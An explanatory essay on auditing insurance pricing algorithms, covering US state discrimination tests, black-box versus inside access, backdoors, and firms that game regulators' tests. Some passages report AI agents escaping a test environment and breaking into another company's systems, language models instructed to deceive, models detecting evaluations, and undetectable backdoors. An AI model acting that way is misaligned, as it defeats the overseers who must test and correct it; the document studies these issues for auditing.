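### Colorado's unfinished test

Colorado passed a law on discrimination by insurance algorithms in 2021 but still hasn't adopted a test for such discrimination. The law bans unfair discrimination on grounds such as race and sex. It also bans insurers from using outside data and algorithms that cause such discrimination, under rules the insurance commissioner adopts, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021).

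The commissioner has adopted rules on how insurers must govern these systems. The rules first applied to life insurers, and InsureReinsure's *Colorado Division of Insurance Expands AI Governance and Framework Regulation* (2025) reports that they have covered car and health insurers since 15 October 2025. Insurers are supposed to describe their tests for unfair discrimination in an annual report, but the state has waived this requirement until it adopts testing standards. ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004* reports that the state reissued a bulletin to that effect on 10 June 2026.

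The state did publish a detailed proposal for life insurers only, in September 2023. Under the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Draft Proposed New Regulation 10-2-xx*, each insurer would test its own applications and policies every year. It would estimate applicants' race and compare approval rates for Black, Hispanic and Asian or Pacific Islander applicants with those for white applicants. The insurer could adjust for age, gender, tobacco use, policy type and amount of cover. It would investigate further only if a difference was statistically significant (p-value below 0.05) and at least five percentage points.

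Some large harms would fall below these thresholds. If an insurer had 5,000 Black applicants and approved them four percentage points less often than similar white applicants, it would refuse about 200 more of them but would not have to test further. An insurer with few applicants from a group could have a much larger gap without further testing. With 1,000 white applicants, 90% of them approved, and 50 Black applicants, the gap would have to be about 12 points to be statistically significant in a simple comparison. The draft would reduce this problem over time, because each year's test would add new applications to the old ones.

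For premiums, the draft's threshold is a price at least 5% above the average for all policies, including those of the group under test. Suppose half of an insurer's customers pay $2.12 per $1,000 of cover and the other half pay $2.00. The first half pay 6% more than the others, but only 2.9% more than the overall average of $2.06, so they fall below the threshold.

If a gap exceeded the threshold, the insurer would look for the variable responsible. It would fit one regression without race and another with it, then compare the coefficients. If a credit score had been standing in for race, its coefficient should change once the regression included race. The draft treats any change in the coefficient of an outside-data variable as proof of unfair discrimination. That is too strict, because almost every coefficient would change slightly in real data. The draft also wouldn't apply this rule to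 an applicant's income, which it counts as a traditional factor, even though income could stand in for race too.

### Estimating race from names and addresses

Colorado doesn't require insurers to collect information such as race, as JD Supra's *Insurers Need to Do Their Homework* notes. The draft therefore tells them to estimate it with Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), which combines a person's name and address:

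P(race | names, place) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(first name | race) × P(place | race)

The symbol ∝ means that the results are scaled to add up to 1. Suppose an applicant has a surname that is equally likely to belong to a Black or a white person, and a first name that is equally common in both groups. If one in 1,000 of the state's Black residents lives in the applicant's neighbourhood, and one in 4,000 of its white residents does, the applicant is four times as likely to be Black as white. Ignoring other groups, the method gives an 80% probability that the applicant is Black.

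Mistakes in these estimates can hide discrimination. Suppose an insurer approves 90% of white applicants and 84% of Black applicants. Of the people it classifies as Black, 80% are Black and 20% are white, while those it classifies as white are 95% white and 5% Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to approval, the measured approval rates are 85.2% for the group classified as Black and 89.7% for the group classified as white. The real gap of six points looks like 4.5 points, which is below Colorado's threshold.

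The errors could also exaggerate a gap. The method is more likely to recognise Black applicants who live in mostly Black neighbourhoods. If insurers approve fewer people there, the applicants it classifies as Black will have a lower approval rate than Black applicants as a whole. In *Colorado Approves Extension of AI Regulation to Health and Auto Insurers* (2025), the law firm Debevoise objects to the method's error rate. This is a reasonable objection to treating five points as a precise limit. But insurers couldn't make the comparison without some estimate of race. A regulator could measure the errors on a sample of volunteers who report their own race.

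### New York's guidance

New York has guidance in force but no numerical threshold. Its Department of Financial Services issued a circular letter in July 2024 explaining how existing discrimination law applies to AI and outside data. Alston & Bird's *New York Department of Financial Services Issues Final Guidance to Insurers* (2024) sets out the steps. An insurer checks whether its system has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer looks for a legitimate explanation and must change the system if there isn't one. Even with an explanation, the insurer must search for a less discriminatory method that still meets its business needs, and adopt that method if it finds one.

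The insurer tests before it starts using a system, regularly afterwards and whenever it makes a material change. It can use its existing data on group membership or infer membership with an accepted statistical method, so New York doesn't require BIFSG.

The letter suggests several measures of disparity but lets insurers choose among them, and the same result can look mild on one measure and serious on another. If 90% of one group and 84% of another are approved, the adverse impact ratio is 84/90, or 0.93, which seems close to equal. But the odds of refusal are 10 to 90 for the first group and 16 to 84 for the second, which gives an odds ratio of 1.71. An insurer that wants to look fair would prefer to report the adverse impact ratio.

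Companies often judge an adverse impact ratio by the "four-fifths rule", a guideline from US employment regulation that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The insurer above would pass easily. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, point out that the guideline isn't a legal rule for establishing discrimination. They call it a crude test that can flag harmless practices and miss others that deserve scrutiny. If a company approves four of five applicants from one group and three of five from another, for example, the ratio is 0.75 even though the groups differ by only one approval.

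In December 2025, Kaitlin Asrow, then the department's acting superintendent, told state legislators that the department had not created AI-specific requirements (Asrow, 2025, *Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems in the Underwriting and Pricing of Insurance*). Its staff were drafting a framework for checking insurers' compliance during market conduct examinations, but this was still at an early stage.

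| | Colorado: adopted rules | Colorado: 2023 draft | New York: guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers covered | Life, car and health | Life | Those using AI or outside data to accept or price customers |
| Who runs the test | Insurer, but no test specified yet | Insurer | Insurer |
| Data | Not specified | Insurer's own applications and policies | Insurer's own |
| How to identify race | Not specified | BIFSG | Existing data or an accepted statistical method |
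| Trigger for further action | None specified | Significant gap of at least 5 points in approvals, or premiums at least 5% above average | Disproportionate adverse effect, with no set number |

Gillis and Spiess recommend running models on a common population, but neither state does this with insurers' models. Colorado's draft test of premiums covers only people who bought a policy.

### Testing many groups at once

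Comparing more than two groups takes more data, because the largest gap due to chance grows with the number of groups. Suppose a model offers cover to 85% of people in each of ten groups. If a regulator tests 100 people from each, the largest difference between any two groups in the sample will average about 11 percentage points, even though the model treats the groups equally. With 10,000 people from each, it will average about one point.

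An auditor may need fewer queries if they are chosen carefully, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) presents a way to choose them. The auditor starts with a set of candidate models and a pool of people sorted by group. Each query contains one person from every group, and the company reveals only how its model's decisions differ between these people. The auditor discards the candidates that would have given a different answer, and sends a new query only if the remaining candidates disagree about it.

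Suppose one candidate model offers cover to everyone under 70 and another to everyone under 75. Asking the company's model about two 40-year-olds would not help, since both candidates accept them. Asking about a 40-year-old from group A and a 72-year-old from group B would show which candidate is right, since only the second accepts the 72-year-old. Once the auditor has ruled out enough candidates, it uses one of the remaining ones to calculate the gaps between groups without querying the company's model again.

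Ajarra and Basu tested the method on three public datasets, including one with four groups. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally much closer to the true gap than those from simple random sampling. They were also usually better than those from a method that tries to reconstruct the whole model, though reconstruction sometimes had almost no error. The experiments compare accuracy after a fixed number of queries, so they don't show what percentage fewer queries the method needs. Each query also involves several people, so with four groups, 1,000 queries can require 4,000 individual decisions.

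The method can also show where gaps are largest. In COMPAS, a dataset about predicting reoffending in the US, the gaps it measured were larger for non-white people with several previous arrests. This could help a regulator decide which profiles to examine next, but Ajarra and Basu warn that such patterns don't prove that a feature caused the gap.

The savings depend on strong assumptions. The candidates must include the company's model or one that makes the same comparisons between groups. If Alder refuses 72-year-olds in only one postcode, and no candidate does this, the auditor could reject all the candidates or settle on a wrong one. The pool must also resemble the population of interest, and the auditor must know each person's group. The basic method assumes honest answers, but another version tolerates some false ones.

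A regulator with a copy of Alder's model would gain little from using fewer queries, because it could price 10,000 drivers from each of ten groups in ten seconds. The Italian researchers had to collect quotes through a website, so they had much more reason to choose their queries carefully. But the method works with yes-or-no decisions, so they would first have had to turn each quote into one, such as whether it was above €1,000.

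## What does looking inside the model add?

Running cases through a model can reveal a fault, but it can rarely show that the model has no faults. A regulator who can look inside the model can sometimes prove a claim about every possible driver.

Suppose Alder's price is the sum of amounts from 300 decision trees, with at most three yes-or-no questions on any path through a tree. Each tree then has at most eight endpoints, each with its own amount, so an extra accident could move a driver between at most 28 pairs of endpoints. The whole model has at most 8,400 such pairs, which a computer can check in under a second. If no such move lowers a tree's amount, an extra accident can't lower any driver's price, however many inputs the model has. With eight inputs, checking this by running cases could take more than five years.

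If some trees lower the amount, the regulator can't yet tell whether the whole model does, because other trees may add more than these subtract. But the regulator now knows which trees to examine. When Alder's model charged a 40-year-old $55 less after an accident, at least one tree must have lowered the amount.

The trees also show which inputs can change each other's effect on the price. If no tree has more than two questions in a row, the regulator can be sure that the earlier shortcut works. For a model with 20 inputs of five levels each, the regulator can then work out every price from 3,121 test cases.

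Reading the trees doesn't show whether $1,040 is a reasonable price. The regulator still needs claims records for that.

### A dispute about black-box audits

Casper and colleagues give five reasons why black-box access is not enough. Cathy O'Neil, whose company does black-box audits, replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. O'Neil calls all five reasons wrong, but accepts three as true and argues that those three don't matter.

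A model can receive so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes testers miss unusual failures. O'Neil's answer is to use all the historical data an auditor can get, which shows how the algorithm treated real people. This is a good defence of testing on full records, but not on 400 invented drivers, since O'Neil's audits don't use synthetic inputs. O'Neil's approach also requires customer data, which a regulator with only black-box access wouldn't have. A new model has no history. The regulator could run it on last year's drivers, but if Alder starts insuring a new type of electric van, those records won't show how the model prices it.

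Black-box access also prevents auditors from studying the parts of a system separately. Suppose Alder's model would raise a driver's price from $1,000 to $2,000, but a separate rule limits increases to 25%. The regulator sees the final price of $1,250 but not the model's $2,000. O'Neil agrees that auditors can't separate the parts, but thinks their job is to decide whether something is going wrong, not where. That is enough for judging this year's prices, but if Alder drops the limit next year, the driver's price could jump to $2,000.

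Casper and colleagues also warn that a system can pass simple discrimination tests while its reasoning remains biased. O'Neil accepts any reasoning as long as the system passes consistently, and recommends using several tests. Several tests would help, since the model that gave group B a discount had equal averages but failed every paired test. But reasoning can matter when conditions change. Suppose Alder's model has learned that owners of an expensive phone make fewer claims. If the manufacturer brings out a cheap version, the pattern may disappear. The regulator couldn't see this risk in past records, but someone who saw the phone among the inputs could ask about it.

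Auditors sometimes try to explain a decision by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. Casper and colleagues call such explanations unreliable, and note that companies can exploit the methods to make harmful decisions look reasonable. O'Neil agrees, but considers nearly all explanations of algorithms nonsense and would rather test for harm. Testing for harm doesn't help where the law entitles people to an explanation, as EU law may for someone harmed by an automated decision.

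The remaining complaint is that black-box tests don't help anyone fix the faults they find. O'Neil replies that auditors shouldn't fix faults, because auditors who sold repairs would have a reason to look for problems they could repair. Florida's hurricane reviewers similarly explain a problem without telling the company how to solve it. A regulator does need to know whether a repair worked, but it could usually find out by testing the repaired model on a fresh sample of drivers, without looking inside.

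Much of this disagreement is about what an audit is for. O'Neil wants to know whether a system is harming people, and for a model already in use, good records are probably the best evidence of that. Casper and colleagues also want to know how a system could fail and why. A regulator approving a model before anyone has bought a policy has to predict such failures, so it has more reason to look inside.

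### Better searches and safer access

Casper and colleagues also point out that access to a neural network's parameters makes it easier to search for failures. An examiner can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change in each input would affect the output, and follow it towards inputs that produce bad results. Many black-box methods estimate the same gradient from a large number of queries. Access therefore helps most with models that have thousands of inputs, such as those that process images. With Alder's 20 inputs, a regulator could estimate a gradient from 21 queries. Gradients don't help with decision trees, whose outputs stay the same between thresholds and then jump.

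Supporting records can also improve the tests. If Alder's records show that its staff tested the model carefully on drivers under 25 but never on drivers over 80, the regulator can concentrate its tests on the older drivers.

Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors analyse the models through a remote connection that prevents them from copying the parameters, or at the company's offices. They compare this with nuclear inspection, for which the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors. Florida's code reviews show that insurance modelling companies will accept similar arrangements.

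An on-site visit may still give inspectors little freedom. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They could investigate only seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report.

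### Measuring the value of access

Goyal and colleagues also tested how much an auditor gains from greater access to a model. For each of three auditing tasks, they trained a small neural network as the auditor and varied its access to the audited model, the number of queries it could make and its size. Access rose from the audited model's answer alone to the scores or probabilities behind it, and then to the hidden layers (the intermediate calculations), starting with the one nearest the output.

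| Task | Models audited | Amount of data | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 queries per estimate | More queries and a larger auditing network |
| Spot a substituted answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 queries per model | More access |
| Spot a lie | 4 language models | 100–3,000 transcripts per model | Access to one hidden layer |

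For the first task, the auditing network estimated the demographic parity gap. Increasing the number of queries reduced its average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, provided the network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced the error by 2 to 10 points, while more access reduced it by only 1 to 3. The small effect of access makes sense because the outputs already contain the information needed to calculate the gap. A regulator with its own copy of the model could reduce the error further by making thousands of queries instead of 100.

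In the second task, the company sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different one. For example, the regulator might ask about a 72-year-old whom Alder's model would refuse, and Alder might send back the model's acceptance of a similar 68-year-old. To make the substitutions hard to spot, the researchers chose similar cases where the model made the opposite decision with about the same confidence.

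The auditing network's score was the probability that it would rate a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing scores 0.50 and perfect detection scores 1. When the network received only yes-or-no decisions, it scored about 0.50 however many queries it made, because one driver's acceptance looks the same as another's. On average, the raw score behind the decision added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing.

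These gains bring the average to only about 0.69, so the network would still rate the honest answer as more suspicious in roughly three comparisons out of ten. The experiment also assumes that the company hands over the real internal calculations for the substituted case. A company could invent those too, though Goyal and colleagues think it is harder to fake several layers than to change one answer. A regulator with its own copy of the model could run the query again, but it would need to know that customers get their prices from that same model.

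### Detecting lies

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used records of four language models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters. In each conversation, a user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model had been told to deceive and got that statement right when not told to deceive. The auditing network received the question and reply but not the instructions.

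The network scored 0.90 on average with 3,000 transcripts and no access to a model's hidden layers. With access to one hidden layer, it scored 0.92 from only 100 transcripts and 0.98 from 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. The value of access also varied between models. From the text of the replies alone, the network scored 0.91 for Gemma but only 0.78 for Mistral.

The results were much worse for kinds of lies that the network hadn't seen in training. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. The new lies included claiming not to know something when a user had stated a harmful purpose, and giving such a user a different answer from the model's usual one. On this last kind, the scores for Llama and Mistral were 0.49 and 0.47, no better than guessing. Adding transcripts or layers sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because the network had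 learned features specific to the lies in its training data.

A pricing regulator could have the same problem. If it trained a detector on models that overcharge young drivers, the detector might detect that fault from a model's internal calculations but miss a fault that affects old drivers.

The experiments on fairness and substituted answers used tiny models with five inputs and hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 numbers, trained on artificial data. A regulator therefore can't use the scores to predict how well it would do with a real pricing model. Alder's trees have no hidden layers, although a regulator could look at which endpoint a driver reaches in each tree. Alder's regulator also sees a price instead of a yes-or-no decision, so it probably starts with more information than the network had at its lowest level of access.

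Goyal and colleagues cite a more direct comparison, an auditing game in which teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. A team with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, while a team that could only query the model did not. The result supports deeper access, but it doesn't show whether the parameters or the training data made the difference.

### What an inspector can miss

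A dishonest developer can sometimes build a model with a fault that no practical inspection will find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires an outside company to train its loan model. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by slightly altering the application, for example by changing the last digits of the loan amount. The company could then sell approvals to the bank's customers.

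Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a developer can add a backdoor to any model in a way that querying can't feasibly reveal. Examiners who can query both the original and the altered model have no feasible way to find an input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of online security does. It covers only examiners who submit queries, so someone who looked inside the model might still notice the backdoor.

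A stronger theorem applies even when examiners have the complete model and its training data. For a training method called random Fourier features, no efficient algorithm can distinguish a model with a backdoor from a clean one. To plant the backdoor, the developer uses the real data and follows the correct procedure, but tampers with the random numbers the procedure requires. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors. The paper has a similar result for a simple type of neural network, assuming that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard.

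The stronger results cover two particular training methods, and Alder's trees use neither. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, shows that if a developer plants a backdoor only by mislabelling training examples, an inspector with full access to the model and enough labelled examples of the trigger can reconstruct that trigger. A developer can plant the strongest backdoors by tampering only with the random numbers used in training, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that whoever checks the model could supply those numbers instead. The checker would then need evidence that the developer had used them, which cryptographic proofs might provide without revealing the model.

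Models can be hard to understand even when they aren't built to deceive. Alder's 300 trees could contain 2,100 questions, and a person could understand each one without seeing how they combine for a particular driver. Large language models are far harder to understand. Casper and colleagues note that researchers have worked out in detail how some networks perform simple tasks, but that doing this for large models remains an open problem.

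An inspector can sometimes answer a narrower question without understanding the whole model. For example, if a driver's group can't be identified from a neural network's internal calculations, that is good evidence the network doesn't treat the groups differently. Alder couldn't expect this result, because postcodes partly reveal group membership. Even if the inspector could identify a driver's group from the calculations, that wouldn't prove the group information affected the price.

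### What to ask when the model is too complex

A regulator that can't understand the whole model could insist on a simpler one or ask for a summary of the complex one. *Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) compares these choices using an economic model in which a regulator and a company want different things from an algorithm, and the regulator can understand only the effects of a few inputs.

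Suppose Alder's regulator can consider only three inputs. Age, accidents and distance explain most of the variation in prices, so a general summary would describe those. Postcode may have little effect on prices overall but still cause most of the price gap between groups A and B, so a regulator worried about that gap should ask about postcode.

Under the paper's assumptions, the company obeys the regulator's limits on the inputs in the summary and uses the other inputs however it likes. If the summary leaves out postcode, Alder can keep charging southern drivers whatever it chooses. Blattner and colleagues therefore recommend targeted summaries, which focus on the inputs most closely connected to the conflict between regulator and company.

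They tested the idea on US credit records. A lender trained a model built from decision trees on more than 200,000 borrowers, using over 500 inputs. These were the gaps in approval rates under different rules:

| Rule | How much more often non-minority applicants were approved |
|---|---|
| No restriction | 4.5 percentage points |
| Simple model only | 3.5 points |
| Complex model, general summary | 0.9 points |
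| Complex model, targeted summary | Close to zero |

The simple model also predicted repayment considerably worse than the regulated complex ones. Requiring a readable model can therefore reduce accuracy without removing much of the disparity. Blattner and colleagues find that a simple model can still be the better choice when the company's aims differ greatly from the regulator's, when a summary can't capture the difference, or when simplicity reduces accuracy only a little.

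Each summary in this study is a linear regression of the model's scores on a few inputs, so a regulator could calculate it from the model's outputs and a suitable set of borrowers' records, without access to the model's internal calculations. The study is therefore more an argument for choosing the right questions than for looking inside the model. It also assumes that the regulator knows as much about the borrowers as the lender does, and that the summary describes the model the lender actually uses.

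### When EU examiners can look inside

The EU AI Act allows inspection of the model itself only as a last resort. Before some high-risk systems go on sale, a notified body, which is an organisation authorised to assess products, must examine them. The European Commission's *Annex VII* page gives the order of access:

1. The notified body examines the technical documentation and, where it needs to, gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
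2. It can require the company to provide more evidence or run more tests. If the company's tests don't satisfy it, the body must run adequate tests itself.
3. If all other reasonable methods have proved insufficient, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model and its parameters.

Public authorities that check high-risk systems on the market follow a similar order and turn to source code last. The European Commission explains that the national financial supervisor is normally the authority for systems that banks and insurers use in their financial services.

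The rule for these authorities mentions source code but not parameters, which leaves a gap for learned models. Alder's source code might contain only the instruction to add up the amounts from 300 trees, while the trees themselves are in the parameters. An authority may be able to get the parameters under more general product laws, because the Act preserves its powers under those laws.

The requirements that examiners would check don't apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which came into force on 27 July, postponed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Stand-alone systems include those used for credit assessment, according to the National Law Review.

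Even then, most financial models won't go through the three steps above. The Omnibus lists the kinds of system that notified bodies can be authorised to assess, and the only stand-alone ones are biometric, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. Companies with other stand-alone systems assess those systems themselves before launch. The Act's high-risk uses include pricing life and health insurance but not car insurance, so a European version of Alder wouldn't face these requirements.

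Examining the model last protects trade secrets and avoids unnecessary work. But an examiner then has to explain why the tests were insufficient, and a test that misses a fault gives the same result as a test of a sound model. If all 400 of Alder's probes pass, the results would give the examiner no reason to ask for the trees. The examiner could instead point to what the tests can't cover, such as the effect of an accident on every possible driver, but it isn't yet clear whether such a general argument would be enough. Florida avoids the question by having its specialists read the code whether or not the outputs look suspicious.

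## Can a company pass the tests and then treat people differently?

So far, the prices Alder shows its regulator have mostly been the prices its customers pay. A company could make the two differ by detecting which requests come from a regulator and giving those an acceptable answer, while customers get the usual one.

Alder could also fit its model to probes it knows in advance. If it knows that the regulator will ask about a 19-year-old in a five-year-old hatchback, it can adjust the model until that price falls to $2,590, and leave 18- and 20-year-olds paying too much. Every customer still gets the price the regulator would get for the same details, so Alder hasn't lied. It may not even intend to cheat, since programmers naturally fix the failures they know about.

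The company could also replace the model after the examination. If the new model gives the same answers as the old one to all 400 probes, the regulator can repeat the examination without noticing the change.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

Between 2008 and 2015, Volkswagen sold nearly 600,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect when a car was probably undergoing an official emissions test. In a laboratory the car sits on rollers, so its wheels turn but nobody moves the steering wheel. When the software detected signs like this, it ran the car's pollution controls fully, but it reduced them on the road.

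The cars met the legal limits in official tests. Drivers noticed nothing wrong, but according to the US Environmental Protection Agency, their cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. These gases harm the lungs. Repeating the official test, even 3,000 times, would not have revealed the problem because it would have shown only how the cars behaved in official tests.

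The deception was discovered because researchers at West Virginia University measured cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. Their results, published in 2014, covered three diesel cars. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while a BMW mostly stayed within it. When California's air regulator followed up, Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars, but the recall did little good. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the following year. In 2017 it pleaded guilty and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in US criminal and civil penalties.

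### Uber's Greyball

Uber began offering rides in Portland, Oregon, in December 2014 without the city's permission. City officers tried to book cars through the app so they could penalise the drivers. Uber had worked out which accounts probably belonged to officials, and used a tool called Greyball to show those accounts cars that didn't exist or to cancel the rides they booked. Other people in Portland got their rides as usual.

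The New York Times revealed Greyball in March 2017, using documents and interviews with current and former employees. Portland later found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to officials, and had blocked 29 ride requests. Uber at first defended the tool as a way to refuse rides to people who broke its terms of service, including some who might attack drivers. Within a week it said it would stop using the tool against regulators.

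The officers could have noticed the difference by comparing their screens with an ordinary customer's on the same street. But they had no particular reason to, because a cancelled ride looks like bad luck.

Volkswagen and Uber had to program this behaviour deliberately, but language models may behave this way without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell tests from real use clearly better than chance, though less well than people.

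### Meta and the Japanese regulators

Meta's case is closer to fitting a model to known probes. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which reprints a December 2025 Reuters investigation, describes how the company responded to complaints from Japan about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity.

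Meta realised that Japanese regulators were judging how well it tackled scams by searching the Ad Library, its public database of advertisements. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that people in Japan most often used to find scam ads. They ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the ads that looked fraudulent. Eventually they found fewer than 100 in a week, and none in the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rules.

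The case became public because Reuters obtained internal documents in which Meta's teams wrote that they wanted problematic content to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". The teams later built keyword lists for other countries to imitate regulators' searches there.

Meta replies that there is nothing misleading about deleting scam ads, because an ad deleted from the library also disappears from Facebook and Instagram. It also reports that user complaints about scams fell by half in a year. The reply is partly fair, because Japanese users were better off without those ads, just as a 19-year-old would be better off if Alder corrected a price on the regulator's list. But the regulators were using the searches to judge all the advertising on the platforms, and once Meta had cleaned up those results, they no longer represented the rest of the advertising.

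Reuters gives no figure for the scam ads that Japanese users still saw. Meta estimated in December 2024 that it showed users worldwide 15 billion ads with clear signs of fraud every day, according to another article in the series, reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, reports that millions of scam ads had generated billions of views in the EU. Its findings concern how Meta assessed and reduced the risk of scams, not the searches. ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta rejected the findings and said it had taken down 159 million ads in the past year.

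### What if the company changes its model afterwards?

None of these companies had to swap models after an examination. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) asked what a regulator could still guarantee if a company did swap them.

In their version of the problem, a model makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer cover. The regulator knows the population and the type of model, but not the particular model. It submits cases, gets honest answers and estimates the demographic parity gap. The company can then switch to any other model of the same type that gives the same answers for the cases tested. Yan and Zhang call the examination manipulation-proof if every model the company could switch to has a gap close to the regulator's estimate:

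|gap(h) − estimate| ≤ ε for every model h that matches the tested answers

Here ε is the error the regulator will tolerate.

An accurate estimate of the gap doesn't guarantee that the gap will stay the same after the test. Suppose Alder refuses all country drivers, whatever model it uses, and offers cover to 400 of 800 town drivers. The regulator asks about 400 town drivers at random and learns that the model accepts about 200 of them. It estimates the gap at 50 percentage points, which is probably right to within five. But if Alder's type of model is flexible enough, Alder can now switch to one that decides differently about the 400 town drivers the regulator didn't ask about. It can raise the gap to about 75 points by accepting them all, or lower it to about 25 by refusing them all.

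With a less flexible type of model, Alder would have much less room to treat people differently after passing the tests. Suppose the regulator knows that Alder refuses everyone above some age and accepts everyone else. The regulator can find the limit among 68 ages with at most seven questions, by halving the range of possible limits each time. Alder couldn't then change the limit without changing its answer to at least one of those questions.

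Yan and Zhang describe a method that always chooses the best next question, and prove that no other method without random choices needs fewer questions in the worst case. Finding those questions takes too much computation in general, so they also give a practical method that uses random choices and needs only somewhat more questions. That method still has to train models repeatedly during the examination, and they tested it only on linear models with small datasets.

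### Why clever questions may not help

With very flexible models, a regulator gains nothing from choosing its questions cleverly. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, consider models that can produce any pattern of decisions. A model's decision for one driver then gives the regulator no information about any other driver, however similar.

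Say that the gap is the share of town drivers accepted minus the share of country drivers accepted. It can be anything from −1, when Alder accepts only country drivers, to +1, when it accepts only town drivers. Godinot and colleagues prove that after the examination the company can still choose from a range of gaps whose width is

width = 2 − (share of town drivers tested + share of country drivers tested)

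If the regulator tests 10% of each group, the width falls from 2 to 1.8. The width depends on how many drivers the regulator tests in each group, but not on which ones. A random sample with the same numbers from each group therefore limits the company as much as the most carefully chosen set.

This also applies to methods that choose each question based on earlier answers. Ajarra and Basu's method, for example, saves queries by ruling out candidate models, but it can't rule out enough of them if the candidates include every possible pattern of decisions. A regulator that doesn't know what type of model a company uses faces this problem, because it has to allow for every pattern.

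Real models can't produce every possible pattern, but Godinot and colleagues show that a similar result still holds if the model can match any answers in the test set while making nearly any decisions the company wants for everyone else. Some large models come close to this, since they can memorise their training examples and still predict well on new ones.

The result is about limiting what a company can do later. A regulator can still use a modest random sample to estimate the gap in the model it is testing.

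### A minimum amount of room

Verma, Padala and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much a company could widen the gap after an examination of a given size. However well the regulator chooses its cases, a company with a fully flexible model can increase the gap by at least

(N − B) / s_max

or by zero if B is larger than N. B is the number of people the regulator tests, and s_max is the number of people in the larger group. N is the number of people whose decisions the company would reverse to make the gap as wide as possible. It consists of everyone the model refuses in the favoured group and everyone it accepts in the other.

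Suppose there are 5,000 town drivers and 5,000 country drivers, and Alder offers cover to 60% of the town drivers and 55% of the country drivers. The gap is 5 percentage points. To maximize it, Alder would accept the 2,000 town drivers it now refuses and refuse the 2,750 country drivers it now accepts, so N is 4,750. Each reversed decision adds 1/5,000 to the gap, and together they add 0.95.

Once the regulator tests a driver, Alder can no longer change that driver's decision. If the regulator uses 1,000 tests on drivers whose decisions Alder would want to reverse, 3,750 such drivers remain untested, and Alder can still increase the gap by 3,750/5,000, or 75 percentage points. After 4,000 such tests, Alder can still increase the gap by 15 points, from 5 to 20, even though the regulator has tested 40% of the population.

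The regulator couldn't really choose so well, because it doesn't know whom the model accepts until it asks. A test set also has to give a reasonable estimate of the current gap, which it won't if it contains only refused town drivers and accepted country drivers. Verma and colleagues have a separate formula for test sets that contain equal numbers from each group and estimate the size of the gap to within a chosen tolerance. These are the results for Alder, using a tolerance of five points:

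| How the regulator chooses cases | Possible increase after 1,000 tests | Possible increase after 4,000 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Only decisions Alder would want to reverse | 75 points | 15 points |
| Equal groups, gap estimated to within 5 points | At least 84 points | At least 51 points |
| At random | About 86 points | About 57 points |

The table only counts changes that favour town drivers, which is why it seems to contradict Godinot and colleagues by showing well-chosen cases doing better than random ones. The 1,000 well-chosen tests would not stop Alder from refusing every town driver and accepting every country driver. The total width of the range is 1.8 whether the tests are well chosen or random.

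Population size matters a great deal if a company can switch models, unlike under the rule of three, where 3,000 random probes prove as much about an insurer with two million customers as about one with 200,000. With 100,000 drivers in each group and the same approval rates, Alder could pass even 1,000 well-chosen tests and then increase the gap by 94 points.

### Why real models leave less room

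The bound assumes that Alder's new model can memorise the answers for the tested drivers and treat everyone else differently, even people very similar to those tested. Many models can't do this. A linear model that accepts a 40-year-old with one accident will usually accept a 41-year-old with the same record, so each test also limits how Alder can treat other drivers.

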